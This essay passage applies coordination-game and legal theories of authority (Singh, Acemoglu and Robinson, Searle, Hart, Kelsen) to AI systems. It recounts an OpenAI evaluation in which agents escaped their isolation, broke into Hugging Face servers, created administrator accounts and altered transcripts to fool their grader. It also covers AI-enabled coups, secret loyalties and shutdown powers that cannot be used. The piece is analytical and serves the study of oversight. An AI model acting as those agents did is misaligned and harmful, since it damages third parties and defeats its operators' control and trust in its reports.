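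Animals also solve problems of this type. When a male speckled wood butterfly flies into a patch of sunlight that another male occupies, the two skirmish briefly and the intruder nearly always leaves. The butterflies respond only to who came first, but people can put a rule into words, so they can agree to draw lots, ask a judge or follow whoever wears a particular hat. Hindriks and Guala therefore define institutions as rules in equilibrium, meaning rules that people can state and have reason to follow as long as others do.

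They also suggest that "acceptance" could mean whatever states of mind an institution needs, and that preferences, expectations and common knowledge may be enough. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. On this reading, people can accept a ruler without thinking he has any right to rule, provided each expects the others to obey.

This helps explain sudden collapses. Suppose most officials in a country want the government to go, but each believes the others are loyal. So they all obey, and their obedience confirms the belief. A public event that shows them how many others are discontented can then end the government in a few days, although nobody's opinion of it has changed.

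A written constitution can work like the rule about who arrived first. Any officer who knew Article 134 could guess which side the other officers would probably take, even though the article did not stop Castillo from speaking. The constitution in force in 1992 offered the same guidance against Fujimori, but it failed. Such a signal works only if people expect others to follow it, and the military's assurance to Fujimori presumably led officers to expect otherwise. The theory therefore explains why either outcome could sustain itself once it had begun, but not how people move from one to the other.

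### Officers who have to pick a side

In *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh (2014) argues that a coup is a coordination problem among members of the armed forces. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that this is because people on the ground find it hard to tell whether a coup will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Singh closely analysed ten coups in Ghana between 1967 and 1981, assembled a dataset of 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants.

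A simple game with invented numbers shows how this works. An officer hears that colonels have moved against the government and must join or oppose them. He gains 1 if he backs the winning side. If he joins a coup that fails, he loses 3, because the government will put him on trial. If he opposes a coup that succeeds, he loses 1, because the colonels will end his career.

| | The coup succeeds | The coup fails |
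|---|---|---|
| He joins | +1 | −3 |
| He opposes | −1 | +1 |

Let p be the probability an officer gives to the coup succeeding. His expected payoff is p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−3) = 4p − 3 if he joins, and p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 2p if he opposes. Joining is better only if 4p − 3 > 1 − 2p, which means p > 2/3. He will therefore oppose the coup if he thinks it has a 50 per cent chance, and join if he thinks it has an 80 per cent chance.

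The table leaves out his opinion of the government. Suppose there are ten officers like him and the coup succeeds if at least six join. Each joins if he expects all the others to join, and opposes the coup if he expects all the others to oppose it. Success and failure are therefore both equilibria, with the same officers, tanks and opinions. All ten might privately prefer parliament and still bring the colonels to power, because each wrongly believes that the other nine have joined the coup.

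Conviction does matter if it is strong enough. Suppose an officer thinks the coup is wrong and would count joining it as a further loss of 1, whether or not it succeeded. He would join only if p were above five-sixths. If he counted joining as a further loss of 2, he would never join, since even certain success would leave him no better off than opposing the coup. A few officers like this can change what everyone else does if the others know about them and lower their own estimates of p.

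Officers in real coups can also wait, and many do. If an officer neither gains nor loses by staying in the barracks, joining is better than waiting only when p is above three-quarters, and opposing is better than waiting only when p is below a half. An officer whose estimate lies between those figures does best to wait. A coup can therefore reach a point where most of the army is doing nothing while both sides try to persuade it that they have already won.

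This explains why people who seize power are anxious to announce it. The colonels' broadcast has no effect under the old constitution, but every officer who hears it knows that other officers are hearing it too, and this may change what they expect of one another. Ben's invalid bid raised the price Ana paid in the auction because it changed what she believed about her rivals, and a void proclamation can put colonels in power in the same way. The economist Michael Chwe has written about how public ceremonies create common knowledge, and Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that Singh draws a good deal on that work. Singh's book also has a chapter on the failed Soviet coup of 1991.

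Singh found a strong correlation between the success of a coup and the plotters' ability to project control. This does not show that appearances decide the outcome, because plotters who really control the capital can usually project control more easily. The interviews can show what officers believed when they made their choices, although knowing how the coup ended may have affected what they remembered years later. Sutton, who reviewed the book for Australian Outlook, thought the data uniformly good and the book a highly credible piece of scholarship, whether or not readers agree with its theory of coups as coordination games.

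Singh also distinguishes coups by top officers, middle-ranking officers and low-level soldiers. Rank should matter in the officers' game because it affects how easily someone can change others' expectations. A general can summon the regional commanders and let each hear the others agree. A corporal cannot, so he has to do something visible, such as capturing a radio station, and hope that people interpret it correctly.

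A president who closes his own parliament starts with an advantage, because he is already at the top of the chain of command and can issue his orders through it. An officer may take part just by following orders as usual. In 2022 that chain failed before Castillo could use it, when the commander of the army, Walter Córdova, resigned unexpectedly a few hours before the address. AS/COA's *Primer*, a chronology by a New York forum on Latin American affairs, treats his resignation as the loss of the military's backing. LatinNews says only that it created some uncertainty, which seems closer to how soldiers must have seen it, since a commander might resign because he refuses to help or because the president wants someone more willing.

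The joint statement by the armed forces and the police removed that uncertainty. An officer who had thought the matter open now knew that the high command opposed Castillo, and that his colleagues knew it too. If he put Castillo's chance of success at one in ten, joining would have been worth −2.6 to him and opposing +0.8. The ministers' successive public resignations would also have lowered his estimate. Castillo had in effect broadcast his proclamation before creating the expectation of success that could have made it effective.

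### Losing office without losing control

In the officers' game, people who lack formal power try to gain control. Control can also outlast formal power. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) model how this happens in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*. They call the power that political institutions give to voters, legislatures and rulers "de jure political power". Groups get "de facto political power" from their wealth, their weapons or their ability to act together, not from institutions.

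The model has a small elite and a much larger group of citizens, who can be thought of as landowners and workers. In each period, the more powerful group chooses the economic rules for that period and whether the country will be a democracy in the next. The landowners want rules that hold wages down, and the workers want a competitive labour market.

Suppose there are ten landowners and a thousand workers, and each worker can produce 10. Under competition the workers receive everything they produce and the landowners earn nothing from it. Repression wastes a tenth of the output, and the workers get 60 per cent of the rest, or 5.4 each. The landowners share the remaining 3,600, so each landowner gains 360 while each worker loses 4.6. The workers lose more in total than the landowners gain, but any one landowner has far more at stake than any one worker.

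Both workers and members of the elite can spend money on de facto power, for example on bribes, lobbying or armed men. Acemoglu and Robinson prove that in equilibrium only the elite will spend, because each of its members has more at stake than a worker does. A worker would pay the whole cost of his contribution and receive a tiny share of the benefit.

The citizens have two other sources of power. Sometimes they manage to organise, as in a wave of strikes or protests, and the model represents this as a random quantity ω, which changes from one period to the next. In a democracy they also have a fixed advantage η, which represents their de jure power. If there are M landowners, each spends u, and each unit of spending produces φ units of power, the landowners win when

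φ × M × u ≥ ω + η

In a nondemocracy, η drops out. Each landowner increases his spending until one more unit would improve his chances by only enough to cover its cost.

Acemoglu and Robinson show that if spending is equally effective under both regimes, landowners are as likely to win in a democracy as in a nondemocracy, a result they call invariance. Landowners gain the same amount from winning in either regime, and one more unit of spending costs the same, so in a democracy they spend more until they have offset the citizens' advantage. Each landowner spends an extra η/(φM), where η is the citizens' advantage, φ is the effectiveness of spending and M is the number of landowners. For example, if φ is 1, ten landowners each spend 5 in a nondemocracy, and democracy gives the citizens an advantage of 20, then each landowner will spend 7 in a democracy. Total spending rises from 50 to 70, which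 cancels the advantage and leaves repressive labour rules as likely as before.

If money buys less influence in a democracy, which seems likely where courts and newspapers are independent, the landowners offset only part of the citizens' advantage. They win less often than in a nondemocracy, but when they do win, they abolish democracy for the next period. The country then moves back and forth between the two regimes.

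Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate this with the southern United States after the Civil War. Freed slaves gained the vote, but for decades the South kept an economy of large plantations and cheap, uneducated labour. White landowners and their allies replaced slavery with disenfranchisement, intimidation, lynching, employers' control of local labour markets and measures that stopped workers from moving away. The history fits the model well, but the model did not predict it, and other explanations of Southern poverty may fit too.

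According to Marino and colleagues' lemma, taking an entry off the list of powers leaves abilities unchanged. The landowners' case shows that the result can be worse, because a group that loses a formal power may have a new reason to build up its abilities. A designer who removes a power and checks abilities the same day may miss this response.

In the model, formal rules can still prevail. If the democratic advantage η is so large that citizens would win even in their worst period against landowners who spent nothing, the landowners may give up and democracy may become permanent. A smaller advantage can instead make the landowners fight harder, because they could lose everything in a democracy. Even when η is large enough for democracy to become permanent, there may be another equilibrium in which the landowners keep spending and sometimes win. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that whether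 democracy becomes secure may depend on expectations, as the outcome does for the ten officers.

Acemoglu and Robinson also study a version of their model in which the political regime is harder to change than economic rules. There the elite may leave democracy in place and still get the economic rules it wants, a pattern they call captured democracy. Repressive rules can even be more likely than in a nondemocracy. In a captured democracy, elections and parliament may be genuine and no one has staged a coup, yet the people with formal power do not make the decisions. They suggest that reforming several institutions at once may break the pattern when a single reform cannot.

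The model assumes that once the landowners' power exceeds the citizens', the rules the landowners choose take effect. But a landowner's bribes and gunmen produce a new rule only if officials apply it and the gunmen obey him. Singh's officers face the same problem. Acemoglu and Robinson explain why someone would pay for control, but not why the people he pays keep obeying him.

### Fear and acceptance

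Searle accepts that people under military occupation may obey orders out of "fear and prudence". He says the occupiers then have power based on force, but not political power, unless the occupied people come to recognise their authority. Relations within the occupying army are still institutional, because its members recognise one another's ranks.

In *Searle's Theory of Social Reality and Some Social Reality*, the philosopher Xiaoqiang Han argues that Searle has generalised from democracies, and that this kind of rule is too common for him to set aside. Dictatorships have survived for long periods without the acceptance of most of their people, and have kept issuing money, passing laws and adopting constitutions. Marches through Red Square or Tiananmen Square looked like acceptance because the authorities designed them to. Searle's theory might explain why the Los Angeles police lost control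 during the 1992 riots, but Han asks how it can explain the successful use of force in Prague in 1968 and in Beijing in 1989.

Han considers two ways Searle could save his theory and rejects both. Searle could count forced acceptance as real acceptance, but that is what the dictators do. Or he could admit that institutional facts do not need acceptance, but his theory is based on the claim that they do.

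Some of Han's examples are weaker than they look. People who hated the Soviet government still took roubles for their work because shopkeepers would take them too. They accepted the currency much the way Americans accept dollars, even if they accepted nothing else about the state. The same person can accept one institution and merely submit to another. Prague in 1968 is also a poor test because the occupying soldiers came mainly from the Soviet Union. It fits Searle's description of an occupation, in which the soldiers have institutional relations with one another but rely on force to control everyone else.

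Beijing is a harder case for Searle, because the army there was the country's own. The usual reply is that a government can frighten a population only through people who are willing to follow its orders. Searle calls the slogan "power grows out of the barrel of a gun" one of the dumbest of the twentieth century, because guns matter when an organised group uses them, and a lone person with a gun is likely to be among the least powerful members of a community. Han concedes that there is probably some acceptance between the man who gives orders from a desk and the people who carry guns. But he denies that this is sufficient, because Searle requires acceptance by enough of the relevant community, which in China is the whole country, not the ruling party.

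Han's reading of Searle is fair, but the requirement seems too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what constitutes an institution from what keeps it in existence. The U.S. Supreme Court, for example, consists of its judges but lasts only if citizens accept its authority. How many people must accept an institution for it to last, and for what reasons, may differ between institutions. A currency fails if shopkeepers refuse it, while a curfew can last as long as patrols enforce it. Hart had already required acceptance only from officials and allowed that citizens might obey out of fear. This view gives up Searle's claim that all political power comes from below, if "below" means the population, but keeps the narrower claim that such power depends on the people who carry out the orders.

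The officers' game suggests that those people need not be willing in any strong sense. A soldier may fire on a crowd because he expects his sergeant to have him shot if he refuses, and the sergeant may be equally afraid of the captain. Each person's fear rests on a belief about what others will do, and the dictator, who is one frail man, depends on the same beliefs. A regime could in principle last for years even if hardly anyone in it, including the soldiers, wanted it to. Hindriks and Guala's version of acceptance covers this case because it requires only that people expect one another to obey. This answers Han's question about how an unaccepted system survives, but with a weaker notion of acceptance than Searle's.

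The weaker notion leaves out whether people recognise a duty to obey, which matters to anyone trying to hold power. People who recognise such a duty will sometimes obey even when nobody is watching. A curfew that rests only on fear ends when the patrols stop. A ruler who relies on fear must therefore keep paying for patrols and informers, and must keep each enforcer convinced that the others will obey. The enforcers can refuse, at least in principle, and this limit on the ruler would disappear if machines did their work.

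Peru after Castillo shows that a government can stay in office with the support of those who enforce its orders and little support from the public. Castillo's removal set off mass protests among his working-class rural supporters. The government of his successor, Dina Boluarte, suppressed them harshly, and at least 50 people died. Boluarte was deeply unpopular but stayed in office for 34 months, until Congress removed her in October 2025. As the former vice-president, she had a stronger formal claim to office than a colonel who seizes power, so the case does not show what force could have done alone. But widespread rejection did not by itself bring her down, while Castillo fell in an afternoon when ministers, officers and members of Congress turned against him.

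Fear can also give way to ordinary obedience as people come to treat the new rules as the ones everybody follows. Peru adopted a new constitution in 1993, the year after Fujimori closed Congress, and it stayed in force after he fell. Judges, ministers and officers spent their careers under it, whatever they thought of its origins. The armed forces cited Article 134 of that constitution against Castillo in 2022.

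## An AI with control but no authority

Castillo failed because soldiers, ministers and members of Congress would not act on his announcement. An AI system that already ran the computers, payments or weapons a government relies on could bring about many of the same results without their help. It might do so with no office, no instructions covering its acts and no rule that gives them legal effect. Four cases need separate treatment:

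- An AI system does things that nobody authorised it to do.
- People keep the formal right to stop a system but lose the means.
- People use AI systems to seize power in place of officials and soldiers who might have refused.
- People obey an AI system's own commands for so long that the commands begin to look like law.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The test, called ExploitGym, ran in isolated virtual computers that OpenAI intended to keep off the internet. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards in its customers' versions to measure what the models could do without them. The models worked as agents, which choose and carry out long series of actions on a computer. Each agent had instructions to attack a program through one specified weakness.

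Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They got around their isolation, exchanged messages on an improvised board and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data.

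Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. OpenAI chose the period they examined, which was 7 to 13 July according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The researchers had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the researchers warn that GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis probably contains errors they did not catch.

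According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also accessed an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and an account at another, unnamed service. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

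The agents' instructions covered none of this. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task, and many agents wrote that it was not. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created. The software treats anyone who holds such an account as an administrator, so it carried out the agents' commands as it would an employee's. But nobody with the power to appoint administrators under the company's rules had appointed the agents. Ben's forged entry in the auction register worked in the same way. In Jones and Sergot's notation, the agents were administrators according to the software but not according to OpenAI. OpenAI could easily resolve the conflict because it still controlled the machines and could delete the accounts.

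### Did the response fit the repair theorem?

Under the repair theorem in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, a designer who may only remove things must cure an illegitimate ability by changing what agents can do rather than the list of their powers. OpenAI's first measures fit this. On 20 July it stopped the tests, removed the administrator accounts, disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages and cut off outside network access. By 23 July it had shut down all work involving that family of research models and locked away their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the attack. Hugging Face had already replaced some of the credentials the agents had taken. A new rule against breaking into other companies would have achieved nothing, since the agents already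 had no authority to do it.

An earlier repair of the same kind had failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that after an alert on 27 June, staff decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way out. The theorem tells a designer where to make a repair, but she can find only the illegitimate abilities that appear in her diagram. The agents used previously unknown flaws, so a diagram drawn on 7 July would not have included the actions that exploited them, and its abilities and powers might have matched perfectly. The paper cites the incident but does not analyse it, so this criticism is an inference from its definitions.

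Some of OpenAI's later measures change neither the list nor the diagram. OpenAI is training models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and to stop or ask for clarification when a task is impossible. This training makes models less likely to use an ability but doesn't remove it. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. If participation in the attack had fallen a hundredfold, seven agents would have joined instead of 700. Seven would probably have achieved much less, because the agents depended on one another's discoveries, although a single agent had found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the rest.

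OpenAI also changed the rules for its staff, who in June had both the power and the ability to stop the test and chose not to. The company now has clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The theorem allows new powers and duties like these only if there is an independent reason for them, and the incident is such a reason.

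### A right to stop that nobody can use

An operator who has the right to shut a system down but no remaining way to do it has an ungrounded power. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, helps define this case by separating two things that people often call control. The mandate is the authority to act for somebody, which that person can revoke. Ownership includes the practical power to keep an agent running or shut it down. Different parties may hold them, as when a vendor runs an agent on a customer's behalf.

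Suppose an electricity company uses an AI system, run by a vendor, to balance its grid. If the company's board revokes the mandate, the system has no authority to act for the company, but it keeps balancing the grid until somebody shuts it down. The board has used its power successfully, and the system is left with an illegitimate ability, like the bankrupt broker who still had the goods. The board's right to have the system shut down is different, because exercising it requires something to happen to the machines.

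In the model, a power can cover several actions, any one of which is enough to exercise it. If the board can send a stop command, telephone the vendor or cut the electricity to the building, its power is ungrounded only if all three have become permanently impossible. This is a good reason to have more than one means of shutdown, but the definition counts a power as grounded too easily in two ways.

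A power counts as grounded if some sequence of events would let its holder use it, even if that sequence depends on someone else's choice. The board's power to shut down an AI system is therefore still grounded if the stop command passes through software that the system manages and the system can choose whether to forward it. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* states that groundedness expresses possible future exercise, not an agent's ability to ensure it. If the system might resist, the board needs to know whether it can bring about the shutdown whatever the system does.

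The definition also ignores the harm that using a power could cause. If cutting the electricity would also black out two hospitals, the board can still do it, but probably never will. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a stricter standard. They do not think that delegating decisions to AI is enough to disempower humanity, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacements for the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In their view, permanent disempowerment requires the loss of every "realistic" means of restoration, and a switch that nobody dares to use is hardly a realistic means.

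Applied mechanically, the repair theorem gives the wrong answer here. The only way to repair an ungrounded power by removing something is to remove the power itself, so the board would give up its right to stop the system. This made sense for the broker, who no longer had any Lego to sell, but for the board it would make its loss of control official. The alternative is to restore the board's means of stopping the system, which counts as an expansion and needs an independent justification. Keeping people able to correct a system that may go wrong seems an excellent justification, but it has to come from outside the formal model, and the paper does not discuss a case like this.

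Even an ungrounded right can be worth keeping. After Fiji's 2000 coup, for example, a citizen could ask a court to uphold the 1997 constitution because nobody had lawfully removed it.

OpenAI could still stop its agents during the Hugging Face incident, so the break-in was not a case of this kind. It stopped them within a day of linking them to the attack, but until then it did not know that there was an attack to stop. OpenAI says that its software for monitoring models' recorded reasoning was not running on these tests, and that it would otherwise have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Records can also be unreliable, as Wijk and colleagues found when they examined transcripts and saw that agents had altered small parts of about 7 per cent of them, apparently to test ways of deceiving the program that scored them. Someone with the right and the technical means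 to stop a system may be unable to use that right if they do not notice the problem.

### Why measures of power miss authority

Researchers who worry about AI systems gaining power often measure it by the outcomes a system could bring about. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2021) defines an agent's power in a given position as how well it could do, on average, across a wide range of possible goals. An agent with more options open to it generally scores higher, whether or not anyone has authorised it to take them.

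According to a lemma in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, a policy never changes abilities. It therefore cannot change any measure calculated only from the states a process can reach and from who can perform which action. For example, the broker could sell the Lego or keep it before his bankruptcy, and he can still do either afterwards. A measure that counts his possible outcomes gives him the same score, although he has lost the institutional power to sell. It also gives the same score to a president and a usurper who can give the same orders to the same obedient army. The paper does not mention such measures, but the conclusion follows directly from its lemma.

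Counting institutional outcomes as well as physical ones would only sometimes let the measure distinguish authority from control. In the framework of Artikis and colleagues, the chairperson would score higher than the visitor because only she can close the meeting, even if both can strike the table. The change would not help in the consignment model, where an unauthorised sale changes the list just as an authorised one does. In either model, an officer who can force the president to sign decrees may score as high as the president.

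A better approach would count the outcomes an agent can reach by doing anything it is able to do, then count those it can reach using only acts it has authority to perform. Suppose a maintenance agent can choose whether to restart a server, whether to copy the customer records and whether to create a new account. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 outcomes. If it has authority only to restart the server, two outcomes are within its authority (restarting the server and doing nothing) and six are outside it. If the company withdraws that authority but leaves the agent's access unchanged, the agent can still reach all eight outcomes, but seven are now outside its authority. The first count measures how much the agent could do, which matters when the concern is damage. The difference between the two counts measures how far its control exceeds its authority.

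### Machines in the officers' posts

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. It describes three ways this could become easier. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them. The people who build AI systems could give them secret loyalties that security tests would miss and that would emerge only later. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than any human at designing weapons, planning, persuading or breaking into computers.

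In this version of the officers' game, machines that obey only the claimant hold some of the ten commands. A coup still succeeds if at least six of the ten commanders, human or machine, back it. A junior officer, whose own choice cannot affect the outcome, thinks each human commander has a 50 per cent chance of joining. The payoffs are unchanged, so he joins if the chance of success is above 75 per cent, opposes the coup if it is below 50 per cent, and otherwise waits.

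| Commands held by machines | Human commanders the claimant still needs | Chance of success | The junior officer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 of 10 | 38% | Oppose |
| 2 | 4 of 8 | 64% | Wait |
| 3 | 3 of 7 | 77% | Join |
| 6 | None | 100% | Join |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values. The claimant can win without machines in most of the posts. Three are enough to make success look likely, which gives people who would have opposed him a reason to join. With six, the coup succeeds whatever people expect, even if officers who think it wrong refuse to take part.

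If the machines were secretly loyal to the claimant, a coup could succeed even if human commanders expected it to fail and opposed it. Unlike Singh's plotters, the claimant would not need to project control before he had it. If Castillo's guards had been machines loyal only to him, he would have reached the Mexican embassy, though he probably would have had no reason to go there.

A ruler who held power through AI may still depend on other people, because machines need repairs, electricity and software, and somebody has to set their goals. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) uses the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between a formal right to command and the probability that people will obey. Shariff argues that power struggles continue in organisations that use AI agents, but that the main leverage moves to whoever controls the agents' objectives and permissions. Shariff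 is writing about businesses and has not yet tested the framework on one. If the argument also applies to coups, it suggests that a general who relied on AI agents would have less to fear from his soldiers and more from the engineers who control the agents.

Davidson and his co-authors worry that there may be very few of those engineers. They recommend that AI developers enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and give several institutions access to the most capable ones. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. In the officers' game, this would prevent a claimant from gaining six commands by corrupting one supplier. Their argument assumes AI that is more broadly capable than people. Until AI can do most of the work of an army or a ministry, a usurper will still need people, who can refuse to cooperate.

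None of this gives the claimant authority. Under the old order, an unlawful arrest by a machine is as void as the same arrest by a soldier. But most legal orders rely on people to treat such an arrest as void, and filling their posts with machines would remove many of the people who could do so.

### Should AI systems refuse usurpers?

One answer is to have AI systems refuse to take part. Davidson and his co-authors want rules under which AI systems will not help anyone stage a coup. The AI company Anthropic has a similar aim in its constitution for Claude, which it published in January 2026 and uses to train the model. Anthropic says there that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials. It asks Claude to refuse as some of them might have done, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether an attempt to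 gain power is legitimate, Claude should consider the process used, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the people involved act openly.

The constitution also covers a break in Claude's chain of authority. Normally Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, from businesses that build on the model and from users, and Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say on safety. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has compromised this arrangement, for example by stealing its weights or trying to train it without authorisation, it should withdraw its help and become passive. It should do the same if Anthropic engages in extreme misconduct through its official processes. Even then, Claude should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist shutdown or retraining.

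In legal terms, Claude should treat the usurper's orders as void but not claim any power to enforce the old legal order against him. This is closer to the position of Fieldsend and Young, the judges who resigned in Rhodesia, than to that of a judge who stays and rules against the regime. It is a cautious choice because a system that fought every order it thought unlawful would be dangerous whenever it was wrong.

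One objection is that an AI system may not be able to tell who has authority. OpenAI describes one of the Hugging Face agents that had stopped because it doubted it should run code on a real company's system. Another agent, which had no power to authorise anything, then wrote "GO" on the message board, and the first recorded that authorisation had arrived and continued. A usurper could forge more convincing credentials, and an attacker could forge evidence of a coup to make a hospital's AI system stop working. Like Kelsen's citizen, the system may treat an order as void at the risk of being wrong, but other people would bear much of that risk.

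Refusal may also be too weak. Some of the Hugging Face agents declined to take part, and one wrote that the others' conduct was "clearly unethical". But Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it. They found only three to six that had considered alerting a human, and none of those had done so. These were OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how Claude would act. It does show that an agent can recognise in its reasoning that an act is unauthorised and then do it.

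A usurper who controls the weights can also retrain the system, and the constitution tells Claude not to resist. Human soldiers' convictions are harder to change quickly. Claude's refusal therefore only delays the usurper, though the delay may still be valuable because coups are often decided in hours. Anthropic accepts this weakness so that people can correct the model. If the model could resist retraining whenever it judged the trainer illegitimate, a mistake in its judgment would be very hard to correct.

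Human commanders make up their minds separately, but if copies of one model hold six commands, all six will probably refuse or all six will obey. A single successful deception could therefore determine what they all do, which is another reason to use several suppliers.

Even a system that could detect every break in the chain of authority would need a rule for when to accept a new chain, because some revolutions bring in governments that most people want. A system that refused to serve any government with an unlawful origin would have been useless to Fiji in 2025, when the Supreme Court accepted a constitution that nobody had lawfully enacted. If the system accepts whichever government is effective, a usurper only has to stay in power long enough to be accepted. Lord Pearce's approach might help in the meantime, since a system could pay pensions and register births for an unlawful government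 while refusing to arrest its opponents. But it would then be making the judgments that divided the Rhodesian judges, as its developer had trained it to. Who decides what the system counts as constitutional therefore matters more as the constitution comes to depend on the system's refusals.

### Could an AI system found a legal order?

Suppose an AI system runs a province's payments, permits and electricity, and begins to issue instructions that nobody has authorised. Officials follow them because pensions would stop if they refused. Ten years later, schools teach the instructions, courts cite them, and hardly anyone remembers the old rules. Neither Kelsen nor Hart wrote about a case like this, so applying their theories to it means extending them.

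Kelsen's account of revolution seems to favour the new order. He thought it irrelevant who made a revolution. He was thinking of people, but his reason was that only the break with the old constitution counts. At the end of his discussion of effectiveness, he calls law "a certain order (or organization) of might." The system's instructions are now effective, so a lawyer who wants to make sense of what officials in the province do will start from those instructions and not from the old constitution.

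Kelsen complicates this in the same text, where he says a constitution can arise either through custom or through an act "consciously performed by certain human beings". Read literally, the second route excludes a machine, but people who follow the system's instructions year after year could still establish by custom that those instructions are law. In that case the people have founded the order, and the system is only what their custom refers to. If a village always settled its disputes by drawing lots, the result of the draw might have legal force, but nobody would say that the lots had made the village's constitution.

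The strongest argument against the new order also comes from Kelsen. He holds that a norm is meaningless if it prescribes what must happen anyway by a law of nature, and that a norm nobody can violate is not a norm. If the system enforces its curfew by locking every door at ten o'clock, nobody can break it, so on this view the curfew is not law. If the system instead stops the pensions of people who go out, they can disobey and take the consequences, as they can with any other law. An AI system could therefore have too much control to be a lawgiver. But the argument excludes only the extreme case, and a system that controlled a whole province would probably use both locks and penalties.

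The same argument applies to enforcers only if they are machines that can do nothing but follow their programming. Kelsen's basic norm is about how officials ought to carry out coercive acts, and an "ought" seems pointless for officials that cannot do otherwise. The machines in question may be able to break rules. The Hugging Face agents had instructions to use one specified weakness, and hundreds of them did something else, so it makes sense to say that agents of this kind ought to follow a rule.

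Hart's theory also requires officials to accept the system's criteria of legal validity. If the province's officials comply only to keep the pensions coming, there is no rule of recognition, however complete their obedience. There would be one if judges treated the system's instructions as the correct standard and criticised colleagues who applied the old law. Legally, a rule of recognition that names a machine would be no stranger than one that names a monarch.

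The case is less clear if the officials are AI systems too. The agents on OpenAI's message board developed conventions for telling one another to hold, stop or veto. One found a way to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the others for "CONSENT or VETO". A second agent vetoed the email as manipulation, and the first did not send it. Another complained that others had ignored its requests to pause. Much of what Hart meant by accepting a rule is following it and criticising those who do not.

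These conventions lasted only a few days, agents often ignored them, and the record doesn't show whether an agent accepted a standard or only predicted what its peers would do. A legal system run entirely by such officials would meet Hart's condition if acceptance is a matter of behaviour, but not if it requires an attitude that machines lack. Hindriks and Guala require less than Hart, since their institutions need only participants who can state a rule and have reason to follow it while others do. On that account, AI agents could have their own institutions, but these would not necessarily be law for anyone else.

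An AI system probably could not found a legal order simply by controlling a territory. The people there could found one that recognised the AI's commands, by treating those commands as binding when they were free not to. Courts looking for acquiescence would want evidence of that freedom, such as the elections and the power of amendment that Fiji's judges considered in 2025. An order that nobody could amend without the AI's consent would be unlikely to pass such tests, however long it had lasted.

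Until courts recognised the new order, the system's acts would be void under the old one, and people relying on them would need some other protection. The de facto officer doctrine would probably not provide it, since nobody would have lawfully created an office for the system to hold. The exception that the International Court of Justice made for Namibia, to spare the inhabitants harm, is more promising. A couple whose only proof of marriage was in the system's records would be harmed if courts ignored those records, just as they would be if a person had kept them.
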